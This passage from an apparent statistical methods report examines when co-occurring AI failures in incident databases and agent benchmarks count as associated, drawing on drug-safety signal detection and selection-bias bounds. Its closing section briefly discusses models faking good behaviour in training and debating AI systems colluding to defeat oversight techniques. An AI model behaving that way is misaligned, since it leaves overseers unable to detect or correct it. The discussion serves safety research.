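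Kaur also calculates when larger benchmarks stop being a practical solution. If a benchmark is limited to 100,000 prompts and the rate is below about 0.0014%, a clean result shifts the odds between that rate and half of it by less than a factor of two. Two independent failures have a joint rate below this threshold when each occurs in less than about 0.37% of replies, so a clean result would be weak evidence about many pairs of uncommon failures.

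All of this assumes roughly independent trials. Prompts written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of independent prompts. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average size of a group of related trials and ρ is the correlation within groups. If 15,000 interactions come from conversations of ten interactions each, and ρ is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 7,900 independent ones. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly when it is substantial.

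The problem is greater when testers adapt. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has run only one trial. That trial can still be informative. If a campaign would find the harm 90% of the time under the elevated rate and 10% of the time under the acceptable one, finding nothing shifts the odds ninefold toward the acceptable rate. Estimating the 90% requires running the campaign on a model known to produce the harm or, for a pair, both failures together.

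### Criteria from drug safety

Drug regulators have long worked with reports that are not a random sample. Doctors, patients and manufacturers send suspected side effects to databases such as the US Food and Drug Administration's Adverse Event Reporting System. Analysts then compare the number of reports that mention both a drug and an event with the number expected if the two were unrelated (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026, *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*). An AI analyst can make the same comparison with one failure in place of the drug and another in place of the event.

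The reporting odds ratio is *ad*/*bc*, calculated from the reports. Its approximate 95% confidence interval is:

exp(ln(*ad*/*bc*) ± 1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* + 1/*d*))

The smallest cell has the most influence on the interval's width. If only three records contain both failures, the interval extends by a factor of at least three in each direction, however large the database. A related measure, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), is the share of records with failure A that also contain B, divided by the share of records without A that contain B.

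The best-known criteria go back to Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, who worked with the UK's Yellow Card database of suspected drug reactions. *Osilodrostat Safety Profile* gives "Evans' criteria" as more than two cases, a PRR above 2 and a chi-squared statistic (a measure of how far the table departs from independence) above 4. A study in the European Medicines Agency's catalogue required at least three reports and a lower 95% limit on the PRR above 1. Liang (2025), in *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)*, set a stricter standard when screening drugs for links to a severe form of muscle breakdown, requiring more than 100 cases, a lower 95% limit on the odds ratio above 1, and a *p*-value below 0.01 after correction for the number of drugs tested.

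The next table applies these criteria to four pairs of labels with published counts. Two pairs are coding-agent faults from *IDE-Bench*, and one comes from the study of child-related incidents. The fourth comes from *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, in which Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) labelled 3,211 failed debates among AI agents. Its labels are consensus failure, where the agents settle on an answer in a flawed way, and recovery failure, where they don't correct an error.

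| Pair | Records with both | PRR | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Evans and colleagues | EMA study | Liang |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrashing and context loss | 599 | 5.5 | 14.7 (12.2–17.8) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Malicious use and sexualisation or exploitation | 100 | 1.4 | 1.7 (1.3–2.3) | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Premature editing and thrashing | 584 | 1.1 | 1.15 (0.98–1.35) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
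| Consensus and recovery failure | 2,523 | 0.9 | 0.34 (0.19–0.64) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The pair with by far the most records, consensus and recovery failures, fails every test. The two appear together in 78.6% of failed debates, which Pitre and colleagues interpret as a sign that they are entangled. But recovery failures occur in 95% of these debates and consensus failures in 83%, so chance alone would produce about 2,539 joint cases, or roughly 79%. The odds ratio suggests a negative association, but that may be a selection effect, because only 11 of the failed debates have neither failure.

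The incident pair shows how arbitrary a cut-off can be. It passes one set of criteria, fails another because its PRR is below 2, and misses Liang's minimum count by one incident. *Signal mining of botulinum toxin type A adverse events* requires at least three reports and either an odds ratio with a lower limit above 1 or a PRR of at least 2 with a chi-squared of at least 4. The incident pair would pass these more lenient criteria. An analyst should therefore choose the criteria before seeing the results. The intervals in the table are somewhat too narrow, at least for the two agent benchmarks, because the same models and tasks appear in many records.

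Tan and colleagues object to sorting pairs into signals and non-signals. They describe two drug-event pairs that both occur about 1.5 times as often as expected, one with an interval from 1.05 to 4.95 and the other from 1.45 to 1.65. Both count as signals, but the second estimate is far more reliable. Publishing the estimate and interval for every tested pair would show this difference and let readers apply a different cut-off.

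### Pulling small counts towards chance

A ratio based on a few records can be very large. In *Safety assessment of Osilodrostat*, three reports linking a hormone drug with one side effect produced an odds ratio of 3,352, with an interval from 955 to 11,767. The information component is the base-2 logarithm of the observed count divided by the expected count. Its lower limit for the same three reports was only 0.39, or about 1.3 times the expected count. A side effect with 45 reports had an odds ratio of 466, but the lower limit of its information component was 4.95, or about 31 times the expected count. The pair with 3 reports therefore looks stronger than the pair with 45 by odds ratio, but weaker by the lower limit of the information component.

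Shrinkage methods move an estimate towards the value expected by chance, and move it further when data are scarce. A simple version adds 0.5 to both the observed and the expected count. If a database contains one incident with both a leak and a false statement, and 0.01 were expected by chance, the raw ratio of observed to expected is 100 but the shrunken ratio is 2.9. With 100 incidents and one expected, the raw ratio is also 100, but the shrunken ratio is 67. Shrinkage is useful for ranking pairs of AI failures because it keeps isolated incidents from filling the top of the list.

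### When two failures may combine to cause harm

Drug researchers also study whether two drugs taken together cause a side effect. Their question involves two exposures and one outcome, so the closest AI equivalent is whether two failures together lead to a particular harm, not whether the failures coincide. *Detecting adverse high-order drug combinations from individual case safety reports* (Bangard, Svendsen and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways to set an evidence threshold for such combinations.

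One rule requires the lower confidence limit for a drug combination's risk to exceed the higher of the two drugs' individual risks. Another fits a logistic regression with a term for each drug and one for the combination, and reports an interaction only if the combination term is significantly positive. These rules can set quite different thresholds. Suppose users suffer harassment in 5% of incidents with neither a leak nor a false statement, 20% of those with only a leak, and 10% of those with only a false statement. For incidents with both, the rate must be clearly above 20% under the first rule and clearly above 35% under the second, because the regression multiplies the two failures' odds ratios when there is no interaction. A rate of 28% would be worse than the rate for a leak alone but would not count as an interaction under the second rule.

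Bangard and colleagues first search for risky drug combinations using a score based on the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws from a fixed set of records. The score is −log of the probability of seeing at least as many affected patients as observed if the event were unrelated to the drugs. A combination with 50 affected patients out of 100 scores higher than one with 5 out of 10, although the proportion is the same. A high score can come entirely from one dangerous drug that doctors often prescribe with a harmless one, so Bangard and colleagues then use the regression to check for an interaction.

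Drug safety reports often leave out some of the drugs and when patients took them, so two drugs in one report may never have been in the patient's body together. Similarly, an incident report that covers a long episode can list AI failures together even though they happened at different times.

### Which reporting biases cancel

Like any odds ratio, the reporting odds ratio doesn't change if people over-report one failure regardless of whether the other is present, but it does change if they over-report the combination. Liang warns about notoriety bias, where publicity about a drug and a side effect prompts more reports of that pair. If press coverage of chatbots that leak information and make false statements doubles the reporting rate for incidents with both failures, it also doubles the odds ratio. Liang also describes masking. For example, statins produce so many reports of muscle breakdown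 that other drugs seem safe by comparison. A large number of abuse reports can hide a link between leaks and false statements in the same way.

Labelling only one cause per record can also hide the contribution of other causes. Liang analysed only the main suspect drug in each report. The highest adjusted odds ratio, 174, was for gemfibrozil, probably in large part because patients took statins alongside it. An AI incident study that records only the primary failure mode could similarly attribute a harm to the wrong failure.

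Strict criteria offer little protection against these biases. In the earlier example where abuse occurred in 20% of interactions, leaks and false statements were independent in use, but their odds ratio in the incident database was 2. Suppose the database grows to a hundred times its original size. It then has 200 records with both failures, 980 with only a leak, 1,980 with only a false statement and 19,400 with neither. The interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.7 to 2.3, and the pair meets all of Liang's criteria. It fails Evans' criteria only because its PRR is 1.8, and a somewhat larger selection bias would raise the PRR above 2.

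Comparing similar cases can remove some distortions. Pitre and colleagues tested whether one error makes another more likely later in the same debate by comparing each case with debates of similar length at the same round. Agents that had agreed too early were 2.8 times as likely to ignore a tool's result afterwards. Early agreement and persistent wrong framing often appeared in the same debate, but the lift was close to 1 after matching. Matching accounts for long debates having more opportunities for every kind of error, but not for the data coming from failed debates.

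### Hundreds of possible pairs

A taxonomy with 24 risk categories, such as the one Allmendinger and colleagues used, has 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 possible pairs. If none of them were associated and an analyst tested each at the 5% level, about 14 would appear significant by chance. So would about 101 of the 2,024 possible combinations of three categories. These numbers would be somewhat lower for rare categories because counts are whole numbers. For example, if 0.2 joint cases are expected by chance, it takes two cases to reach significance at the 5% level, and two or more occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

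The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 276 pairs needs a *p*-value below 0.00018. If chance predicts one joint case, an analyst would need to observe seven, rather than the four needed without the correction. The correction keeps the probability of any false alarm below 5%, but it will often miss real associations between uncommon failures.

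The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. The analyst ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 times its rank divided by 276, the number of pairs tested. That pair and every pair with a smaller *p*-value count as associated. If 20 pairs pass, the twentieth *p*-value can be as high as 0.0036. The procedure is designed to keep the expected share of false alarms among the reported pairs below 5%, so about one of the 20 would be false. This is a sensible standard for choosing pairs to investigate further, but Bonferroni is more suitable for a headline claim about one pair.

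Researchers already use both corrections in related work. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* adds a Benjamini-Hochberg threshold to the usual minimums of three cases, a PRR of 2 and a chi-squared of 4. Pitre and colleagues also apply Benjamini-Hochberg to 252 tests of how the design of a multi-agent system affects its failures, but those tests don't examine pairs of failures.

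The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every pair the analyst examined, including those left out of the publication. An analyst who looks through all 276 pairs and tests only the most striking one has still made 276 comparisons. A safer approach is to choose promising pairs in half of the data and test them in the other half. All records of one event need to go into the same half, or the test will partly reuse the evidence that suggested the pair.

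### Reliable labels and rare labels

Statistical significance means little if annotators disagree about which failures are present. Content analysts commonly treat an alpha (a measure of agreement between annotators) of 0.80 or more as reliable, and one between about 0.67 and 0.80 as enough for only tentative conclusions, a convention associated with Klaus Krippendorff. The study of child-related incidents had an alpha of 0.67 for failure modes and treated its findings on them as provisional.

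Agreement figures are hard to compare across studies. In Pitre and colleagues' validation, annotators' sets of labels had a Jaccard overlap of 82% for broad categories and 73% for detailed ones. Unlike alpha, the Jaccard index doesn't correct for chance agreement, so the 0.80 cut-off doesn't apply to it. Pitre and colleagues also compared two automated annotation runs for one detailed label, premature consensus. The runs agreed on 81% of the debates, but agreement was only 0.62 after correction for chance.

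A study of pairs should also measure agreement on the pair, by treating "both failures present" as a separate label. This can require far more double-checking than the single labels do. If a pair occurs in 2% of incidents, a random sample of 150 will include about three examples, too few to show whether annotators agree on it. Annotators could instead check every record in which either of them found the pair, along with a random sample of the rest.

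The dataset also has to be large enough to contain the failures in question. Pitre and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples from their failed debates and counted how many of their 26 most detailed labels appeared at least once.

| Debates sampled | Detailed labels found |
|---|---|
| 50 | 80.8% |
| 200 | 91.9% |
| 500 | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.2% |
| 3,211 | 100% |

Fifty debates were enough to find every broader category, so a small sample can support a rough taxonomy. But a sample can miss a larger share of pairs than of labels. One that finds 21 of the 26 labels (80.8%) can include at most 210 of the 325 possible pairs (65%).

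Even the full dataset provides little evidence about the rarest combinations. Agents misread a tool's output in 14 debates and treated different answers as equivalent in 55. If these errors were independent, the expected number of debates containing both would be only 0.24, and there would be a 79% chance of seeing none. An analyst who reports that such a pair never occurs should therefore include the number expected by chance, so that readers can judge whether its absence is informative.

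### A test designed for complaints

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a threshold for databases in which people report bad experiences with a particular system, including an AI system. The test looks for groups of people who suffer disproportionate harm, not for pairs of failures. It flags a group if its share of the reports exceeds its share of all users by more than a chosen factor, β, so each group's share of users must be known.

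The result can support a claim about actual harm if reporting rates don't differ too much. If the ratio of reports to harmful events in a group is at most *b* times the ratio for everyone, the group's risk of harm is at least β/*b* times the average. With β = 1.75 and *b* = 1.25, the risk is at least 1.4 times the average.

Dai and colleagues designed the test to run continuously as reports arrive. Its thresholds remain valid however often someone checks, whereas an ordinary 5% test checked every week would raise false alarms far more than 5% of the time. The thresholds also include a Bonferroni correction for the number of groups. They tried three versions of the test on US reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, with 29 groups defined by age and sex. With β at 2, the tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 69 reports. This is good evidence that a modest number of complaints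 can reveal a large disparity when the population is known. But the vaccine is an easier case than most AI systems because the government tracks who has received it.

An analyst could adapt the test to pairs of failures by treating interactions with a leak as the group and a false statement as the harm. In the earlier database with no clean interactions, 9.2% of the records with a false statement also contain a leak, compared with 1% of all interactions, so leaks are overrepresented by a factor of 9.2. If the analyst assumes that *b* is 1.25, false statements seem at least 7.3 times as common in interactions with a leak as on average. But double failures in that example are much more likely to be reported, so the correct *b* is also 9.2. With that value, the lower bound on the risk is 9.2/9.2 = 1 times the average, which is consistent with independence.

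Probably only the company knows what share of interactions contain a leak, and perhaps nobody knows *b*. Dai and colleagues also exclude catalogues of separate accidents, such as the AI Incident Database, because their method needs individual reports about one system. The method would suit a chatbot company's complaints channel much better.

There appears to be no established threshold for reporting pairs of AI failures. Evans' criteria are for drugs and side effects, Kaur's calculations are for single harms, and Dai and colleagues' test is for groups of people. Pitre and colleagues publish counts and lifts for pairs of AI failures but set no minimum count for reporting them.

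### Rare but severe combinations

The strongest argument against strict thresholds is that the most dangerous pairs may be too rare to meet them. Suppose that in three cases a chatbot gave out someone's home address along with a false accusation against them, and strangers then threatened that person. Liang's minimum of more than 100 cases would exclude this pair until there were 98 more victims, and it would be indefensible to wait that long.

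*Validation of Statistical Signal Detection Procedures in EudraVigilance Post-Authorization Data* compared statistical screening of European drug-safety reports with the usual methods for finding side effects. Of 405 medically important side effects, screening found 217 (53.6%) earlier, by an average of about two and a half years. It flagged another 79 later than the usual methods and missed 109 (26.9%) during the study. For each side effect it found earlier, reviewers had to assess about seven flagged drug-event pairs. Even a permissive threshold can therefore miss many real problems, but a false alarm leads only to an extra assessment if specialists review every signal before anyone acts on it.

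The right threshold therefore depends on what happens after a pair passes it. Kaur derives the required evidence from how bad each mistake would be. If deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, a clean test result must reduce the odds of danger to 1 to 100 before deployment. The same reasoning supports a low threshold for investigation. If missing a dangerous combination is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary review, a review is worthwhile whenever the odds of danger exceed 1 to 100, so one well-documented case could be enough to justify it.

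A published association needs more evidence because readers may treat it as a fact about AI systems, often without a specialist checking it. An organisation can publish the three address cases immediately as confirmed examples, with their details and severity, and a law may require it to report them regardless of the statistics. Before claiming that the two failures are associated within a database, it could reasonably require at least three independently confirmed events, an interval that excludes 1 after correction for all the pairs examined, and acceptable agreement on both labels. Claiming that the failures are associated in ordinary use also requires known inclusion probabilities, or a random sample on the scale of the 50,000 interactions needed to detect a doubling in the running example. Without either, the analyst can describe the cases but should not estimate the association in use.

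## Bounds, sensitivity analysis and the statement of uncertainty about dependence

An analyst who doesn't know the inclusion probabilities can still work out the range of values the data allow for an association, though this range is often wide. The main tools come from probability theory, econometrics and epidemiology. Researchers have begun to propose them for AI incident data, but only for single harms or the effect of automation, not for pairs of failures.

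### What a confidence interval leaves out

A confidence interval describes how much an estimate would vary if the same collection process ran again. The interval for an odds ratio depends only on the four counts, so it does not reflect how the cases got into the data.

In the earlier database where abuse reports made leaks and false statements look associated, the 95% interval for the odds ratio with about 226 records runs from 0.4 to 9.8, which includes the true value of 1. With a hundred times as many records, the interval narrows until it excludes 1, and the analyst becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

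### What two separate rates allow

Suppose an analyst knows only that failure A occurs at rate *p* and failure B at rate *q*. The joint rate can't exceed either of them, because every double failure is also a case of A and a case of B. There is also a lower limit. The share of units with at least one failure is *p* + *q* minus the joint rate, and this share can't exceed 1. Therefore:

max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) ≤ joint rate ≤ min(*p*, *q*)

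These are the Fréchet bounds. In the running example, leaks occur in 1% of interactions and false statements in 2%, so the joint rate is between 0 and 1%. This means 0 to 1,000 double failures among 100,000 interactions, or a lift of 0 to 50. The bounds always include the rate expected under independence, so they cannot show dependence by themselves.

Bounds can show that a high joint rate is weak evidence of dependence. In the failed debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, 83% had consensus failures and 95% had recovery failures. Those two rates alone force the joint rate to be between 78% and 83%, so the published 78.6% could not have been very different.

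The same bounds apply to more than two failures. For Dung and Mai's ten safety techniques, the probability that all ten fail together is at most 10%, which is its value under perfect correlation. The lower bound is zero, because some of the techniques might never fail under the same conditions. Independence gives one in ten billion, so it is not the best case.

A developer can narrow the bounds without labelling any pairs by publishing the rate of each failure within each topic. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 interactions concern living people and contain 800 leaks and 200 false statements, while the other 95,000 contain 200 leaks and 1,800 false statements. Each group can have at most 200 double failures, so the upper bound falls from 1% to 0.4%. If the developer published the share of interactions with at least one failure, readers could calculate the joint rate exactly. If that share is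 2.98%, the joint rate is 1% + 2% − 2.98%, or 0.02%.

### What missing cases allow

The economist Charles Manski is known for bounds that deal with missing data. The true share of cases with some feature is an average over recorded and unrecorded cases:

true share = (share among recorded × fraction recorded) + (share among unrecorded × fraction unrecorded)

Only the share among unrecorded cases is unknown, and it must be between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0 and then to 1 gives the lower and upper bounds. The distance between them equals the fraction of cases that are unrecorded, so the bounds are informative only if most cases are recorded.

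*IDE-Bench* shows how wide these bounds can be, because it reports no labels for the roughly 2,830 runs that succeeded. The joint rate of thrashing and context loss over all 6,000 runs is 10% if none of the successful runs had both faults, and 57% if all of them did. The odds ratio is 14.7 among failed runs, but it could be from 0.4 to about 90 over all runs.

Incident databases miss far more. Suppose a database has 20 incidents with both a leak and a false statement and 100 with only one of the two. If these 120 are 10% of all such incidents, the true share with both is between 1.7% and 92%.

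The analyst can do better by assuming a range for the reporting rates.

| | Recorded | Assumed reporting rate | Possible true number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both failures | 20 | 5–20% | 100–400 |
| Only one failure | 100 | 1–5% | 2,000–10,000 |

The lowest possible share of pairs is 100 out of 10,100, or about 1%, and the highest is 400 out of 2,400, or about 17%. The raw share in the database, 20 out of 120, is also 17%. Under these assumptions, the raw share is too high unless pairs and single failures have the same reporting rate.

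The share depends on the ratio of the two reporting rates, not their absolute levels. If pairs are *k* times as likely to be reported as single failures, the true share is 1/(1 + 5*k*) in this example. The assumed ranges allow any *k* from 1 to 20. A follow-up study showing that *k* is from 3 to 6 would narrow the share to between 3% and 6%, even if nobody knew how many incidents go unreported.

This range does not account for chance variation. With only 20 recorded pairs, the 95% interval for the raw share runs from about 11% to 24%. Combining that interval with the range for *k* gives a true share between 0.6% and 24%.

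The share of pairs is a Jaccard index, so it doesn't show whether the failures coincide more often than chance predicts. Suppose the single failures are 50 leaks and 50 false statements, and the system handled 100,000 interactions. The same reporting rates then allow an odds ratio from 0.36 to 39. In this example, the seemingly precise range of 1–17% is compatible with a negative association, independence or a very strong positive association.

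The accuracy of these results depends on the assumed reporting rates, and there are few measurements to base those rates on. Mengesha and colleagues cite survey research in which about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complained to a US government body or a Better Business Bureau. A rate of a few per cent is therefore reasonable for single failures that people notice. The rate for a news-based database is probably lower, since most complaints never become articles.

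Mengesha and colleagues also discuss data from the telecoms company Verizon for November 2023 to October 2024, in which about 87% of security incidents at large financial firms were confirmed data breaches, compared with 28% across the financial sector. They think the high figure mostly reflects selection, because large firms usually resolve an attack internally if it exposed no data. If the true share at large firms were also 28%, attacks with a breach would have been about 17 times as likely to enter the data as attacks without one. This estimate is rough because the sector figure has its own selection problems, but it suggests that a ratio near the top of the assumed range is possible.

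### How much selection would explain the association

Sensitivity analysis estimates how much selection alone would be needed to produce the published association. As derived earlier, the observed odds ratio is the true odds ratio multiplied by the selection bias factor. If the observed odds ratio is 4 and the factor is also 4, the true odds ratio is 1, which means there is no association.

The analyst can then look for inclusion probabilities that give this factor and judge whether they are realistic. In the next table, the target population is all incidents involving a chatbot, so the "neither" column covers incidents with other failures, such as abuse. The probabilities in each row give a selection bias factor of 4.

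| Both failures | Leak only | False statement only | Neither | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1% | 1% | 1% | The combination attracts four times as much notice as any other incident |
| 10% | 5% | 5% | 10% | A leak or false statement alone attracts half as much notice as the combination or another failure |
| 20% | 5% | 1% | 1% | A false statement adds nothing by itself but quadruples the notice that a leak attracts |

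None of these patterns is far-fetched for a database built from news articles. The first row requires a factor of only 1.26 at each of the six filters between a failure and a record. The second could arise if journalists find abuse by chatbots more interesting than leaks. The third could result from a rule that excludes harmless false statements unless they accompany a harmful leak. An odds ratio of 4 from such a database is therefore weak evidence of dependence in use. An odds ratio of 40 would be harder to attribute to selection alone, since the pattern in the first row would then require the combination to attract 40 times as much notice.

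An analyst has a much stronger case if each failure is detected separately. Separate detection can't raise the odds ratio, so the true ratio would be 4 or higher.

The analysis should also cover the confidence interval. If the interval around the odds ratio of 4 runs from 2.5 to 6.4, a selection bias factor of 2.5 is enough to reduce the lower end to 1. An analyst who considers any factor from 0.5 to 3 plausible should divide the lower end by 3 and the upper end by 0.5, which gives a range from 0.8 to 13.

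In *IDE-Bench*, a run's inclusion probability is its chance of failing, so the required pattern is easier to judge. For thrashing and context loss to be independent over all 6,000 runs, the selection bias factor would have to be 14.7, as would happen if failure rates were 100% for runs with both faults, 71% for runs with neither and about 22% for runs with exactly one. It would be strange for one fault to make failure so much less likely. The mix of models could produce some of this pattern, because weak models often stop early and fail without showing either fault, but it is unlikely to explain the whole association.

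### Manski bounds and the E-value in a proposal for AI incidents

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose using Manski's bounds and the E-value, a sensitivity measure, on incident data. They study how much more often a failure turns into harm when a system acts without human review. Incident databases favour highly visible events, so an apparent effect of automation could come from selection. They say the bounds on the effect widen as the fraction of unreported incidents grows, but they leave the calculation to future work.

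Their invented example of an automated lending system shows how quickly the bounds widen. Under high automation, 85% of failures cause harm, compared with 15% under low automation, a difference of 70 percentage points. If 10% of failures at each level go unrecorded, the true difference is between 53 and 73 points. Once about 41% go unrecorded, the bounds include zero. Public incident databases almost certainly miss more than that, particularly failures that someone caught before they did harm. Without further assumptions, Manski's bounds therefore couldn't establish that automation affects harm, let alone that two failures are linked.

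Srivastava and Sah also set sample-size targets, including more than 500 incidents with at least 75 from systems with low automation. These targets would help to distinguish a threefold effect from chance, but they do not protect against selection bias. Their requirement for the number of deployments behind the incidents is more useful against that bias.

Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced the E-value in 2017 to assess confounders that nobody measured. The E-value is the smallest risk ratio that a confounder would need to have with each variable to explain the observed risk ratio, *RR*, entirely:

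E-value = *RR* + √(*RR* × (*RR* − 1))

For a risk ratio of 4, the E-value is about 7.5. Srivastava and Sah give the E-value formula in their discussion of selection bias and correctly describe it as concerning a confounder. Selection is a different problem because inclusion in a database is a consequence of the failures rather than a cause. Selection could easily produce an association even when its E-value is high.

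Louisa Smith and VanderWeele published a version for selection in 2019, in *Bounding Bias Due to Selection*. It supposes that some unmeasured factor is related to both the outcome and the chance of being selected, and finds how strong these relations would have to be if they were all equally strong:

E-value for selection = √*RR* + √(*RR* − √*RR*)

For a risk ratio of 4, this gives about 3.4.

Selection can bias the association between two failures without any unmeasured factor, because the failures themselves affect inclusion. In the earlier notation, the selection bias factor is (s₁₁/s₁₀) × (s₀₀/s₀₁). The first ratio is the factor by which a false statement raises the chance of inclusion when there is a leak, and the second is the factor by which it lowers that chance when there isn't. Two ratios of 2 are enough to produce an odds ratio of 4, as in the second row of the sensitivity table.

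Quoting the confounding E-value of 7.5 would therefore make the association seem much more robust to selection than it is. Any single threshold also does not show whether selection that strong is likely. The four inclusion probabilities take more space to report, but someone who knows how the database works can check them.

### Assuming independence and saying so

Another way to handle uncertainty about dependence is to assume independence and say so. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) sent about 90 safety-related prompts to four language models, up to 100 times each, and treated every reply as an independent trial. Broadwater calls this a "modeling abstraction" and warns that the uncertainty estimates may be too optimistic if replies are correlated.

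The expected number of failures does not depend on the assumption that replies are independent, because it is the number of replies multiplied by the failure rate. But correlation affects how far the actual number could differ from the expected number. If the correlation between replies to the same prompt were 0.5, then under the standard correction described earlier, 9,000 replies to 90 prompts would provide about as much information as 178 independent ones. Broadwater avoids much of this problem when comparing temperatures (the setting that controls how random the replies are) by resampling whole prompts to calculate the intervals.

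Broadwater's assumption is about repeated replies, not different failures. Each reply gets exactly one label, such as harmful, gibberish or failure to refuse, so the only pair of failures the data can record is gibberish and harmful, which has its own label. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, 1.26% of replies were harmful and 6.10% were gibberish, so if the two were independent, about seven of 9,000 replies would be both. The published table includes these mixed replies in the harmful count, with only a note that they were rare, so readers can't compare the actual number with seven.

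Assuming independence between two failures is much riskier than assuming it between replies. An analyst who multiplies a 1% leak rate by a 2% rate of false statements and reports a joint rate of 0.02% has assumed that the failures are not linked, which is the question under study. If the analyst states this assumption, readers know where the figure came from, but not how wrong it could be. Printing the Fréchet bounds of 0 and 1% beside the figure would show them.

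### Tiers, uncertainty factors and abstention

Mengesha and colleagues grade estimates by where they come from. Tier 1 is direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports. Tier 2 combines partial sources, and Tier 3 is a plausible range given by experts. If that range spans more than two orders of magnitude, or the experts can't agree, the estimate goes into Tier 4 and the analyst abstains. A conclusion gets the confidence level of its weakest input.

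The analyst also chooses an uncertainty factor, *u*, for each quantity, and the 95% interval runs from the estimate divided by *u* to the estimate multiplied by *u*. For the question about chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues used a factor of 2 for the number of harmful conversations and 1.5 for the number of relevant conversations. Simulating values within these limits gave weights of 58.6% to "mitigating" (use is growing while harm per use falls), 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "escalating". Publishing all three weights is more honest than publishing only the most likely category, but the weights depend on uncertainty factors that the analysts judged informally.

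Their simulation draws each quantity independently, which is another assumption about dependence when applied to pairs of failures. Lift is calculated from the joint count, the two separate counts and the total. Suppose the total is known and the three counts each have an uncertainty factor of 2. If their errors are independent, lift has an uncertainty factor of about 3.3, so an estimated lift of 3 could be from 0.9 to 10. If under-reporting affects all three counts equally, the factor is only 2. In the worst case, where the joint count is too high by a factor of 2 and both separate counts are too low by the same factor, the estimated lift is too high by a factor of 8.

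The abstention rule would also need adapting, because its result depends on which quantity the analyst reports. In the example with 20 recorded pairs, the share of pairs ranged from 1% to 17%, well within two orders of magnitude. The odds ratio from the same data ranged from 0.36 to 39, slightly more than two orders of magnitude, so the analyst would abstain. Abstaining seems right for a claim about dependence, since the range includes both a negative and a strongly positive association.

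Abstention can also discard useful information. Any range that starts at zero spans infinitely many orders of magnitude, so the rule, read strictly, would forbid reporting that the joint rate is between 0 and 1%. A developer deciding whether a combination of failures could affect more than 1% of interactions needs only the upper limit. Publishing the bounds without a point estimate would be better.

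Mengesha and colleagues also compare two periods, because a bias that stays the same cancels out of the trend. This could work well for pairs of failures, since a constant selection bias factor would cancel when an analyst divides one year's odds ratio by another's. If the observed odds ratio rises from 2 to 4, the true one has doubled, whatever the factor is. This fails if selection changes between the years, for example because a famous case makes journalists look for the same combination. Readers couldn't recognize that problem from a tier label alone, since the label describes the type of evidence and not the direction of its bias.

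### Expert judgement

Abraham and colleagues propose that panels of experts interpret incident data, after finding that media reports of self-driving car incidents barely tracked the mandatory collision reports. They demonstrate the idea with their own reasoning rather than a panel's. They exclude incidents outside California and those involving supervised Teslas, then read the remaining reports for signs of a change in risk. They pick out Waymo's first incident in February 2016, the arrival of its competitor Cruise in June 2022, and the October 2023 incident that led to Cruise's withdrawal.

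Abraham and colleagues conclude that people who combine incident data with knowledge of the context can make well-grounded judgements about risk. Their demonstration is limited evidence for this. It assumes that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so that changes in the number of incidents mostly reflect changes in miles driven. They acknowledge that it therefore identifies changes in deployment, not in the underlying risk. It was also not a blind test, because they had already analysed the mandatory reports.

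Experts could still help estimate how often two failures occur together. They might know that two labels describe the same fault, that a database changed its scope, or that a lawsuit brought a particular combination to public attention. But experts who follow the same news the database draws on may share its bias, and their agreement with it would then look like independent confirmation. A developer could test a panel of experts by asking it to estimate the joint rates of several pairs, then comparing those estimates with the results of a random audit the panel has not seen.

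A panel should also publish its reasons, particularly when it overrules a calculation, so that readers who disagree can see where judgement replaced the rule. In their analysis of deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues explain why they classified the latest period as "endemic and unmitigated" when their classification rule gave "endemic and mitigated". They did so because no intervention had been shown to reduce the risk at a structural level.

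### Arguments from shared causes

Dung and Mai judge dependence without any failure counts. They consider seven AI safety techniques and seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a model learning early in training to fake good behaviour. Three of the techniques are vulnerable to almost all the same conditions: training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Dung and Mai attribute this largely to the standard training process the three share.

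Dung and Mai consider debate and representation engineering largely complementary. In debate, AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. This could expose a model that is faking good behaviour, but it depends on preventing the systems from colluding. Representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity, doesn't depend on this but could fail against a model that is faking good behaviour. Both techniques could fail, by Dung and Mai's analysis, if a model generalises from its safety training in dangerous ways. They call the whole analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain".

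This kind of argument can identify a reason for dependence before any failure has occurred, which no incident database can do, but it can't show how strong the dependence is. Suppose two techniques each fail 80% of the time when a shared condition holds and 2% of the time otherwise, independently in both cases. If the condition has a 5% chance of holding, the techniques fail together about nine times as often as independence predicts. If it has a 0.1% chance, they fail together only 2.4 times as often as independence predicts. A table of shared vulnerabilities would look the same for both probabilities.

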